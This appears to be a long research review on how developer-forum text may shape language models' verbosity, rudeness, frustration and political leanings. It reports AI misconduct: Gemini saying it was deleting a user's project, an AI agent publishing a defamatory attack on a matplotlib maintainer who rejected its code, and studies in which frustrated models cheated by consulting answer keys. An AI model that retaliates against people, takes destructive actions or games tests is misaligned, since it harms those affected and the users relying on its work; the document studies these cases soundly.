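The usual tests may miss the problem. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for overlong replies and reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based on length alone. On the Stack Exchange questions, the simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the votes.

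Developers who know about length bias can evidently reduce it, at least where answers are easy to check. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of reward models on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. An older model chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better with concise correct solutions, choosing them 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 56% to 71% for wordy ones.

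### Model answers beside Stack Overflow's

Early comparisons mostly found that assistants' answers to Stack Overflow questions did not resemble the ones the site's users had accepted. If assistants had inherited the site's manner, the two should have been similar. Kabir and colleagues put 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They balanced the sample by popularity, date and type of question, and labelled the answers sentence by sentence.

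Researchers judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers verbose, meaning that they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary information. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the accepted human answers. This probably understates the usual difference. Human answers varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens compared with 88 for ChatGPT's, so a few very long posts must have raised the human average above the length of a typical answer.

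Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, often because they were thorough and well phrased, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers in the main sample contained errors. In a separate analysis of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's language was more formal and less negative than the humans'.

Other studies from the time disagreed about whether ChatGPT was long-winded. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) also rated human answers as more concise. But in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), the researchers preferred ChatGPT's answers for 97 of 130 questions, partly because they found its explanations clear and concise. The disagreement may depend partly on whether a reader considers explanations helpful or unnecessary.

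Newer models are no closer to the forum's style. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 363 Stack Overflow questions about chip-design languages and gave each one to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers then judged the model's answer and the accepted human answer.

| Judgement | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose (unneeded background or summaries) | 5.8% | 69.1% |
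| Redundant (such as several overlapping solutions) | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Preferred for readability | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The raters could see which answer came from a model, so some may have marked what they expected to find. Only one engineer judged each question, though a second person who checked a subset agreed about 92% of the time. Chip design is also a small part of programming. Still, a twelvefold difference in verbosity is hard to explain by the raters' expectations alone, and it is in the same direction as the earlier results. Comparing the 69% with the 77% from 2023 doesn't measure progress, because the two teams defined verbosity differently.

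Language models are also wordy outside programming. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tested models from several companies on a range of question sets, and in most cases their responses were substantially longer than the reference answers.

Hu and colleagues found that readers can prefer a model's answer while agreeing that it is padded. A company that trains on such preferences has little reason to move towards Stack Overflow's style.

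### How developers make coding assistants brief

Coding assistants that work inside a programmer's terminal or editor often write much less than chatbots do. A user may see only "Fixed the failing test." The assistants' developers have described how they get this result, and they don't mention forums.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Claude Code is the company's coding assistant. Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's new model, was "quite verbose" compared with the previous one. Anthropic says this verbosity made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. To reduce it, the company says it used training, instructions to the model, and changes to how the product displays the model's reasoning.

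The developer put the instructions in the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation and that users normally don't see. On April 16, the developer added a line with instructions to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. (A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or edits a file.)

Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length limit, but when users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. On one of these tests, the limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on April 20, four days after adding it. A model that does some of its reasoning in the text it writes can perform worse when it has to be terse, while a human expert can reason fully before giving a short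 reply.

Settings can also control the length of a model's answers without written instructions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a verbosity option that programmers can set to low, medium or high. Prompts also change quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed the Claude Code team in July 2026, reports that the team had recently cut the system prompt by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' work worse. If fewer instructions about length remain, more of the assistant's brevity must come from its training or from the way the product displays its work.

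Anyone who wants to measure a coding model's natural terseness should therefore test it directly, outside any product. The April changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so the same model could have seemed curt in one place and talkative in the other on the same day.

### How much credit the corpus deserves

Coding assistants probably don't get their terseness from Stack Overflow, or at least not mainly. When models answer the site's own questions without special instructions, they write more than its users do. Developers then have to work to shorten the output, and they have reason to, since every token costs money and a programmer watching an assistant edit files doesn't want a paragraph after each step.

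Forum text may still make a model's answers shorter, even if preference training lengthens them by more. The finished assistant would then be wordy, but less so than it would have been without the forum text. Comparing assistants with human answers can't detect this effect. That would require training models with and without the forum text and comparing the length of their answers.

Forum text might also affect what a model leaves out when told to be brief. An assistant limited to 100 words could drop the explanation, the caveats or the courtesies. Stack Overflow contains millions of examples that leave out the courtesies first. A researcher could test this by giving the same word limit to base models trained with and without forum text, then checking which parts of the answer disappear.

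## Irreverence, rudeness and frustration

Some developer discussions go beyond leaving out a greeting and include mockery, swearing and despair. Nobody appears to have trained models with and without those exchanges and compared their manners. The closest controlled experiment used a much ruder forum. Other evidence comes from tests of how models react to repeated failure and from two well-known incidents. Google's Gemini berated itself over code it could not fix, and an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work.

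### Adding 4chan to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan to C4, a web corpus filtered to remove toxic text. They pretrained small models (Olmo-1B) on mixtures containing from zero to 25% 4chan text, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

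The models then continued 3,000 passages from each of two test sets. ToxiGen contains hostile and harmless statements about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to lead to offensive endings. Perspective API, the classifier that Longpre and colleagues used on the Pile, scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the models less toxic by asking for respectful language in the prompt, by using SFT and DPO (a form of preference training), and by steering. Steering involves finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations away from it as the model generates text.

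| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
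| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that.

The steering rows somewhat overstate the 4chan model's advantage. Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and at medium and strong settings it hurt the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, because the two were then about equally good at prediction. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage after SFT was only about two points. After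 DPO, it was 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. The DPO result is more impressive because companies use preference training on real assistants.

Rude text here makes the base model ruder and the finished model more polite, an outcome that none of the four earlier predictions included. An assistant's courtesy is therefore not evidence that its pretraining text was courteous, or even that the text had no effect.

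### Why rudeness may become easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on plenty of toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the directions overlap. The paper measures how entangled a concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

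Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. As an invented example, if rudeness and informality had an overlap of 0.8, pushing a reply one unit away from rudeness would also push it 0.8 units away from informality, making the model stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large.

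The team tested the idea on a toy model that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. When they gave it more data on the rarest features, those features became much less entangled. In the real models they used a less direct measure, testing how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head (one of the small components that make up a layer). Adding 25% 4chan data raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but more heads became very accurate, and steering uses only the 30 best. The explanation is plausible, but part of the support comes from a model far simpler than any that people use.

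It may not carry over to developer forums, because people are rude in different ways there than on 4chan. The board's posts are full of slurs and hostility towards whole groups, which Perspective API detects easily. A maintainer's rudeness is more often impatience or condescension towards one person, which such classifiers tend to miss.

The amounts of toxic text also differ greatly. Toxic GitHub threads make up about 0.015% of the StarCoder2 data, by the rough estimate given earlier, and a 10% share of 4chan is more than 600 times that. If the effect on the untreated model shrank in proportion, those threads would raise its RealToxicityPrompts score by about 0.02 points. Nobody knows whether the effect is proportional, but an effect that small would fit the earlier finding that removing code and Stack Exchange hardly changed toxicity. Such a small effect would also mean that developer rudeness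 on its own is probably too rare to give a model the clear representation that made 4chan's rudeness removable.

As in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, none of the test passages resembled a bug report. The 4chan model may have become ruder only when the context suggested that a 4chan poster was writing.

### Gemini's self-criticism

In June 2025, Duncan Haldane, the chief executive of JITX, posted a screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool and said it was deleting his entire project. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the first such reports to June 23.

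The best-known example followed in July. A Reddit user had left Gemini working on a compiler in the code editor Cursor and returned to find a long log of failed repairs. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes how Gemini's messages became more self-critical. Gemini began by expressing cautious optimism, and two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". After four more attempts it wrote "I am defeated", but it continued for more than 20 further attempts, calling itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report, it repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

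Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it (Brodkin, 2025, *Google Gemini struggles to write code*). One Reddit user had another explanation: "people like me wrote comments about code that sound like this". TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reports a third theory, from The Register, that Gemini had learned from gloomy fictional robots such as Marvin the Paranoid Android.

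A looping bug and an unfortunate choice of training text could both be real, since they explain different parts of the log. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, which may be enough to explain why the sentence about disgrace appeared 86 times. But a loop doesn't explain why the sentence was about disgrace, or why the tone had been getting worse for dozens of attempts before the repetition began. Google's figure of under 1% is a share of all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with long debugging sessions, so the rate among failed sessions could be far higher.

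The wording offers a few weak clues about where it came from. Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession and its family, which sounds like a person and not a robot. Sarker and colleagues found that programmers put themselves down in public on GitHub. But Gemini's prediction that it would end up in a padded room doesn't resemble a normal bug report, and could have come from a programmer's joke, a novel or almost anywhere else.

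Experiments could separate the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Looping bug | Despair appears only where the model is also repeating itself |
| Programmers' comments | Despair is worse in coding than in other failed tasks, and milder in a model pretrained without developer discussion |
| Fictional robots | Despair is milder in a model pretrained without stories about AI |
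| Post-training | Base models from different developers are about equally despairing, but the finished assistants differ |

### Measuring frustration

A team that included Anthropic researchers has since run some of these tests. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models a task and then rejected every answer, right or wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests from real users or questions such as what the capital of France is. The rejections were usually neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were sarcastic or insulting. The team collected 4,000 responses from each of nine models, and another AI model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. A second rater agreed to within one point on 78% of a sample.

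Google's Gemini models and its open Gemma models produced the most frustrated responses. In conversations with eight rounds of puzzle answers, more than 70% of the runs with the largest Gemma 3 model reached a score of 5 or higher, the level of "Why is my brain struggling?", compared with less than 1% for the Qwen, OLMo, Grok, Claude and GPT models. That Gemma model's average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth. A Gemini 2.5 Flash response contained an apology for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle", while the most frustrated Claude responses the team found contained capital letters and the occasional "ugh" or "argh".

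So the despair can occur without a loop or a programming task. That weakens the case for blaming programmers' comments alone, although a model could have learned the tone from programmers and then applied it to puzzles. The study had no debugging condition, so it can't show whether code makes the problem worse.

The team compared the base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo to find out which stage of training was responsible. A base model doesn't hold conversations, so they gave every model the opening of a frustrated Gemma reply, reworded to remove Gemma's style, and had it write the rest. The three base models behaved similarly. On the text questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's.

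The models differed more after post-training. When the opening was only 20 tokens long and still calm, 2% of the continuations from Gemma's base model expressed high frustration, compared with 6% from post-trained Gemma and none from post-trained Qwen or OLMo. Soligo and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies distress in Gemma but reduces it in Qwen and OLMo. They couldn't say which part of Gemma's post-training does this, because Google has not published the details. They also had no access to Gemini's base model.

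Pretraining text therefore seems to give all three models some capacity for despair. Developer discussion may be one source, but the models also learned from much other human writing about failure. The large differences that users notice come mostly from later training, as predicted in the last row of the table.

The same study shows that post-training can easily change this. The team used DPO to train Gemma to favour calm replies, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, each with one calm and one frustrated reply. Across all the tests, including those without numbers, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall. Ordinary SFT on calm replies did not work. However, when the team started the DPO-trained model partway through a very distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

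In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test in 2026 on the next generation, Gemma 4. Its frustration still rose with each round but stayed far below Gemma 3's. When they edited the models' earlier replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 3 continued in that tone, while Gemma 4 dropped it. Gemma 3's activations also drifted further than Gemma 4's from the assistant-like direction that Lu and colleagues had described. One of Dhoot and Shah's guesses is that repeated rejection weakened the Assistant persona in Gemma 3. If so, despair would be one of the behaviors that appear when that persona weakens, and a software maintainer's bad temper might be another, but nobody has looked for it.

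Frustration may also affect what a model does. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that simply rejecting Gemma 3's answers made the model more likely to break rules. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call these results preliminary. They also review work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who strengthened a "desperation" direction in a model's activations and found that the rate of cheating on tasks rose from 5% to 70%.

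A coding assistant's work can fail tests over and over, much as the experimenters repeatedly rejected the model's work, so a frustrated assistant might start to cheat on the tests. For someone relying on its code, that would be a worse problem than melodramatic messages in the log. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute such reactions to the whole range of human attitudes to failure in pretraining text, and don't single out those of programmers.

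### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The second incident involved anger at another person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes how an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster in February 2026. He closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution.

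The agent responded with a blog post titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. It looked through Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, and claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". "It's insecurity, plain and simple," it wrote. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent posted a link to the attack in reply to the closed request (Willison, 2026), and later apologised.

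In a second post, Shambaugh explains that the maintainers originally rejected the code because they had set the task aside for beginners, not because of its quality. He says he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it. After more discussion, the maintainers decided the change wasn't worth making at all.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. A text file called SOUL.md sets an OpenClaw agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. The anonymous owner came forward in mid-February and published the file, which appears in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. It is a more aggressive version of the OpenClaw default:

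| OpenClaw default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions." |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Read the fucking file/docs." |

The file also included "Don't stand down", "Brevity is mandatory", "Swear when it lands" and "Champion Free Speech". Whoever wrote it had more or less described the stereotypical programmer and asked for most of the attitude, so the case is poor evidence that models are rude without being asked. However, the file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole", and it contained no instruction to write about people who rejected the agent's code.

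### Instructions and imitation

The instructions explain the agent's combativeness better than the content of its post. They contain nothing about gatekeepers or going through a maintainer's record to embarrass him, so those ideas must have come from elsewhere. The agent's argument that people should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it, is common in open-source disputes and close to a principle of the hacker ethic. The post ran to about 1,100 words even though the file made brevity mandatory, so the conventions of angry blog posts may have outweighed that instruction.

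But such posts are common well beyond software. One commenter on Shambaugh's article thought the post was just a generic "callout" adapted to the situation. A model could have learned the form from disputes among novelists or video-game fans and filled in the programming details from the GitHub thread.

In terms of the mixture formula, the file could have raised the weight of a combative programmer persona, while the training text supplied what such a persona tends to say. Both would then have been necessary. The file itself may not be entirely human work. Its owner wrote that he couldn't tell which model had added or changed some lines, including "Don't stand down". If a model wrote that line, part of the agent's stubbornness came from a model.

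The post probably can't be traced to any training corpus, because the owner rotated the agent among models from several companies and no public record shows which one wrote the attack. He says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and that his messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He has an obvious reason to play down his part, but The Decoder reports that Shambaugh believes him. Shambaugh also says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something similar through their own websites. If he is right, post-training normally prevents this kind of attack, at least when the request is explicit.

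The Gemini and matplotlib incidents became famous because they were strange, so we can't infer from them how often such things happen. People don't share screenshots of a chatbot politely admitting that it is stuck. The rejection tests measure rates of despair under controlled conditions, but no equivalent test exists for hostility towards maintainers.

A team could create one by having agents submit code to a private copy of a project and then rejecting their submissions. Some agents would have MJ Rathbun's file, some the OpenClaw default and some no personality instructions at all. The same agents would also propose edits to an encyclopedia, which the team would reject too. If only the agents with Rathbun's file attacked anyone, the file would be the main cause. If agents without it attacked maintainers but not encyclopedia editors, training on developer discussion would be a plausible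 cause, and the team would have a reason to pay for models pretrained with and without that data.

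## Libertarian views and hacker ethics

Researchers who give political questionnaires to language models often describe the results as "left-libertarian", an outlook different from the free-market libertarianism stereotypically associated with programmers. On economic questions, most models give left-leaning answers, and most of the political documents in their training data lean left too. None of the studies below varied the amount of code or developer discussion in the training data, so they can't show how that text affects a model's politics.

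### Two meanings of "libertarian"

The label usually comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The person taking it chooses one of four levels of agreement, with no neutral option, and receives two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian. "Libertarian" here means permissive about personal conduct and protective of civil liberties. Someone who wants to legalise marijuana and raise taxes on the rich is left-libertarian on this test, while a free-market libertarian is right-libertarian.

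Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte used the term "left-libertarian" in a 2023 study of ChatGPT. According to the review in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass when Hartmann's team reworded the test, but moved towards the centre when they negated the statements. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) places every model tested in the same quarter. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, and most of the tests put most of the models left of centre.

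Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a partial exception. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three AI judges labelled models' replies in political conversations as liberal or conservative. Most models leaned liberal on nearly everything, but Grok was conservative on security and national strength and liberal on social justice. The paper calls this a "libertarian-populist" profile. This profile doesn't fit the programmer stereotype well, though, because the cypherpunks deeply distrusted the security state.

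The compass may also make models look more libertarian than they are. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that critics have accused the test of a libertarian bias. A statement like "all authority should be questioned" is easy to agree with, whatever one's views on taxes. Comparing two models' scores on the same test is therefore more informative than interpreting either score alone.

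### Political documents in the training data

The most thorough study of where these views might come from is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), since revised to cover newer models. It compares the politics of three open models with the politics of the text each was pretrained on. The models are Pythia, trained on the Pile; Falcon2, trained on the web corpus RefinedWeb; and OLMo 3, trained on Dolma 3. For OLMo 3, the study also covers Dolmino 3, a more selective corpus used in the last part of pretraining, and the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

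They randomly sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning left or right, the document received that label. If the models chose opposite leanings, it received Gemma's label.

| Training data | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
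|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset contains between 1.66 and 6.28 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The post-training data contains less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided.

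The imbalance may be larger than these figures suggest. On a set of hand-labelled news articles, the two models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly mistaking the rest for neutral. Ceron and colleagues also checked the result by counting documents from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of these documents in the three datasets that record web addresses. This check is less independent than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning.

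A larger problem for studying programmers' politics is that the labels include no libertarian category. The instructions to the labelling models defined left as "Democratic/progressive" and right as "Republican/conservative". A blog post in favour of legal drugs and lower taxes fits neither definition and could receive any of the three labels.

### Where the data stands on free markets

Fortunately, the study also scored the documents on eight separate policy issues. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed a position, and the researchers combined the counts:

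score = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The score is 1 if every document with a stance supports the position and −1 if every one opposes it. For example, 611 documents in the Pile supported "liberal economic policy", meaning free markets, deregulation and privatisation, and 1,680 opposed it, so its score is (611 − 1,680) / 2,291, or −0.47. The same calculation for the other issues gives a rough picture of the Pile's politics. The last column compares this with the usual position of free-market libertarians.

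| Position | Supporting | Opposing | Score | Free-market libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal economic policy | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 | Support |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts, less debt) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 | Support |
| Expanded social welfare | 971 | 447 | +0.37 | Oppose |
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | +0.54 | Mostly oppose |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,697 | 887 | +0.51 | Mostly support |
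| Law and order (policing, surveillance) | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 | Mostly oppose |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 | Divided |
| Open foreign policy (trade, global institutions) | 792 | 559 | +0.17 | Divided |

Text in the Pile leans against the free-market libertarian position on all four issues that concern money or regulation. It clearly favors the libertarian position only on a liberal society, which most American liberals would also support. The other datasets lean the same way as the Pile on every issue.

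Ceron and colleagues asked language models about 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, such as a proposal to make childcare free for at least three days a week. Overall, the models opposed free-market economic policy and spending cuts, and favoured welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society. If they had picked up free-market views from programmers, those views should have appeared in these answers. The models also differ from the technology founders in the survey described earlier, who were conservative on regulation.

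### How far the correlation goes

To measure how closely each model matched its data, the team calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the data's scores across the eight issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Model | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
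| OLMo 3, after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3, finished assistant | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average is 0.88. Pythia's 0.66 is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93. The team attributes this to Pythia's many invalid answers, a common problem with base models. This is unfortunate because Pythia was trained on the Pile, the dataset here with the most clearly documented developer discussion.

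The base version of OLMo 3 had the same leanings as the finished assistant, only weaker. This is some evidence that a model's politics begin in pretraining and that post-training mainly amplifies them. But the team could follow all the stages for only one family of models, and its post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data. Post-training that pushed in another direction might give a different result.

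Ceron and colleagues warn that their correlations do not establish cause. They found that data and models lean the same way, but this doesn't show that changing the data would change the model by a matching amount. In their results, the four pretraining datasets are also so alike that their scores correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of the Pile and RefinedWeb at 0.997. Falcon2 would therefore match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, even though it trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation can't show that a model learned its views from its own corpus rather than from something all the corpora share, such as the prevailing opinions on the English-speaking web.

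The study is even less able to isolate developer text. Before sampling, the team removed the parts of each dataset focused on code or mathematics. Hacker News and Stack Exchange may have stayed in the Pile sample, but the results don't separate them from the rest. For Falcon2, the team sampled only RefinedWeb, although the study lists Hacker News and Reddit among the model's other training sources.

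Some code-like text still got through. When the team sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the second-largest group (1,579 documents) was about processing lists in Python. A model is unlikely to have learned much about taxation from these documents. The sample doesn't show how often developer discussion is political, because the team drew it only from documents already labelled neutral.

To estimate roughly how much Hacker News could affect the overall balance, suppose that a fifth of its text takes a political side and that shares of text and documents are about equal. Hacker News makes up 0.62% of the Pile, so its political documents would make up about 0.12% of all the Pile's documents and about 2% of the political ones. About a fifth of the Pile's political documents take a stance on free markets. If the same share of Hacker News's did, all in favour, removing them would move the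 Pile's score on liberal economic policy from −0.47 to −0.50. If every political document from Hacker News supported free markets, removing them would move it to −0.62.

The effect could still be larger in some contexts. A prompt that looks like a Hacker News comment gives much more weight to the people who write such comments, according to the mixture formula, so a model might answer like a social democrat on a general questionnaire and like a libertarian in a thread about app-store rules. Ceron and colleagues' prompts contained no such clues.

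### Training models on partisan text

Feng and colleagues tested cause and effect directly by further training two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centre collection from each source. The centre text from Reddit came from forums that weren't about politics. To avoid creating hateful models, the team removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

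Neither model could fill in a questionnaire reliably, so the team used indirect methods. They gave RoBERTa a compass statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" in the blank. GPT-2 wrote a short response to the statement, and another program classified whether the response agreed with it.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text to the right. The largest reported change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. That is six points on a 20-point scale, from about 35 million tokens of text. But it was unusual. These are RoBERTa's average changes:

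| Source of further training | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Training on more partisan text, or on the same text more times, did not move RoBERTa to the political extremes. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model's original leanings are hard to change.

Reddit influenced the models more than news did, especially on social questions, so a technology forum could plausibly shift a model's answers too. However, the team chose these Reddit forums for their partisanship, whereas most developer discussion is about software. The models were also far smaller than current ones and had not been trained as assistants.

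The team also measured the existing political leanings of 14 models without training them further. One was Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, but the team drew no conclusion about code. Models in the BERT family were more socially conservative than GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the BERT family learned more from books and the GPT models more from the web, where writing tends to be more liberal. If they are right, the overall mix of sources affects a model's politics, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

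### Neutral text can shift the scores too

A model's score on a political test could change after training on developer text without its politics changing. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small assistants on eight datasets. Four contained political text, such as news articles and conversations with voters. The other four should have had no bearing on politics, and included film reviews, summaries of scientific papers and mathematics problems. They paired the datasets by type of task, which gave 16 comparisons for each kind of text.

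| Result | After neutral text | After political text |
|---|---|---|
| Social score changed significantly | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Economic score changed significantly | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Film reviews and mathematics changed the scores as often as politics did. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points, and scientific summaries moved Mistral's by 4.3. Both changes are several times the average economic change that Feng and colleagues got from partisan text, although the models and methods were different.

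Kamal and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that such tests measure political views at all, since people do not change their opinions on taxation after reading formulas.

Their results don't rule out the test entirely, though. In at least 12 of the 16 pairs, the neutral and political versions of a model had significantly different social scores. The content seemed to affect where a score ended up, even if it didn't affect whether the score moved. But the paired datasets also differed in length, style and format, so it's hard to be certain that the politics caused the difference.

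Anyone testing developer text would need a similar control, such as the same model trained on recipes.

### Answers that change with the wording

Political tests are also sensitive to small changes in the question. Röttger and colleagues found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the four compass answers. When not forced, models often gave no valid answer. Three of the four GPT models they tested never chose an option, and the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral, still failed to choose one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the invalid replies, 95% included a statement that the model could not have an opinion.

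The team then kept the forced choice but reworded the question in ten ways that meant nearly the same thing. When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" a statement instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers across the ten wordings on 23 of the 62 statements. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant with every wording.

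The next experiment is the most relevant to programmers' libertarianism. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to argue for or against each statement in free text, for example in a blog post or on a podcast. The model's usual answer changed on about a third of the statements, mostly in a right-libertarian direction. On economic statements, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's went from left to right. On social statements, 84.6% and 69.2%, respectively, went from authoritarian to libertarian.

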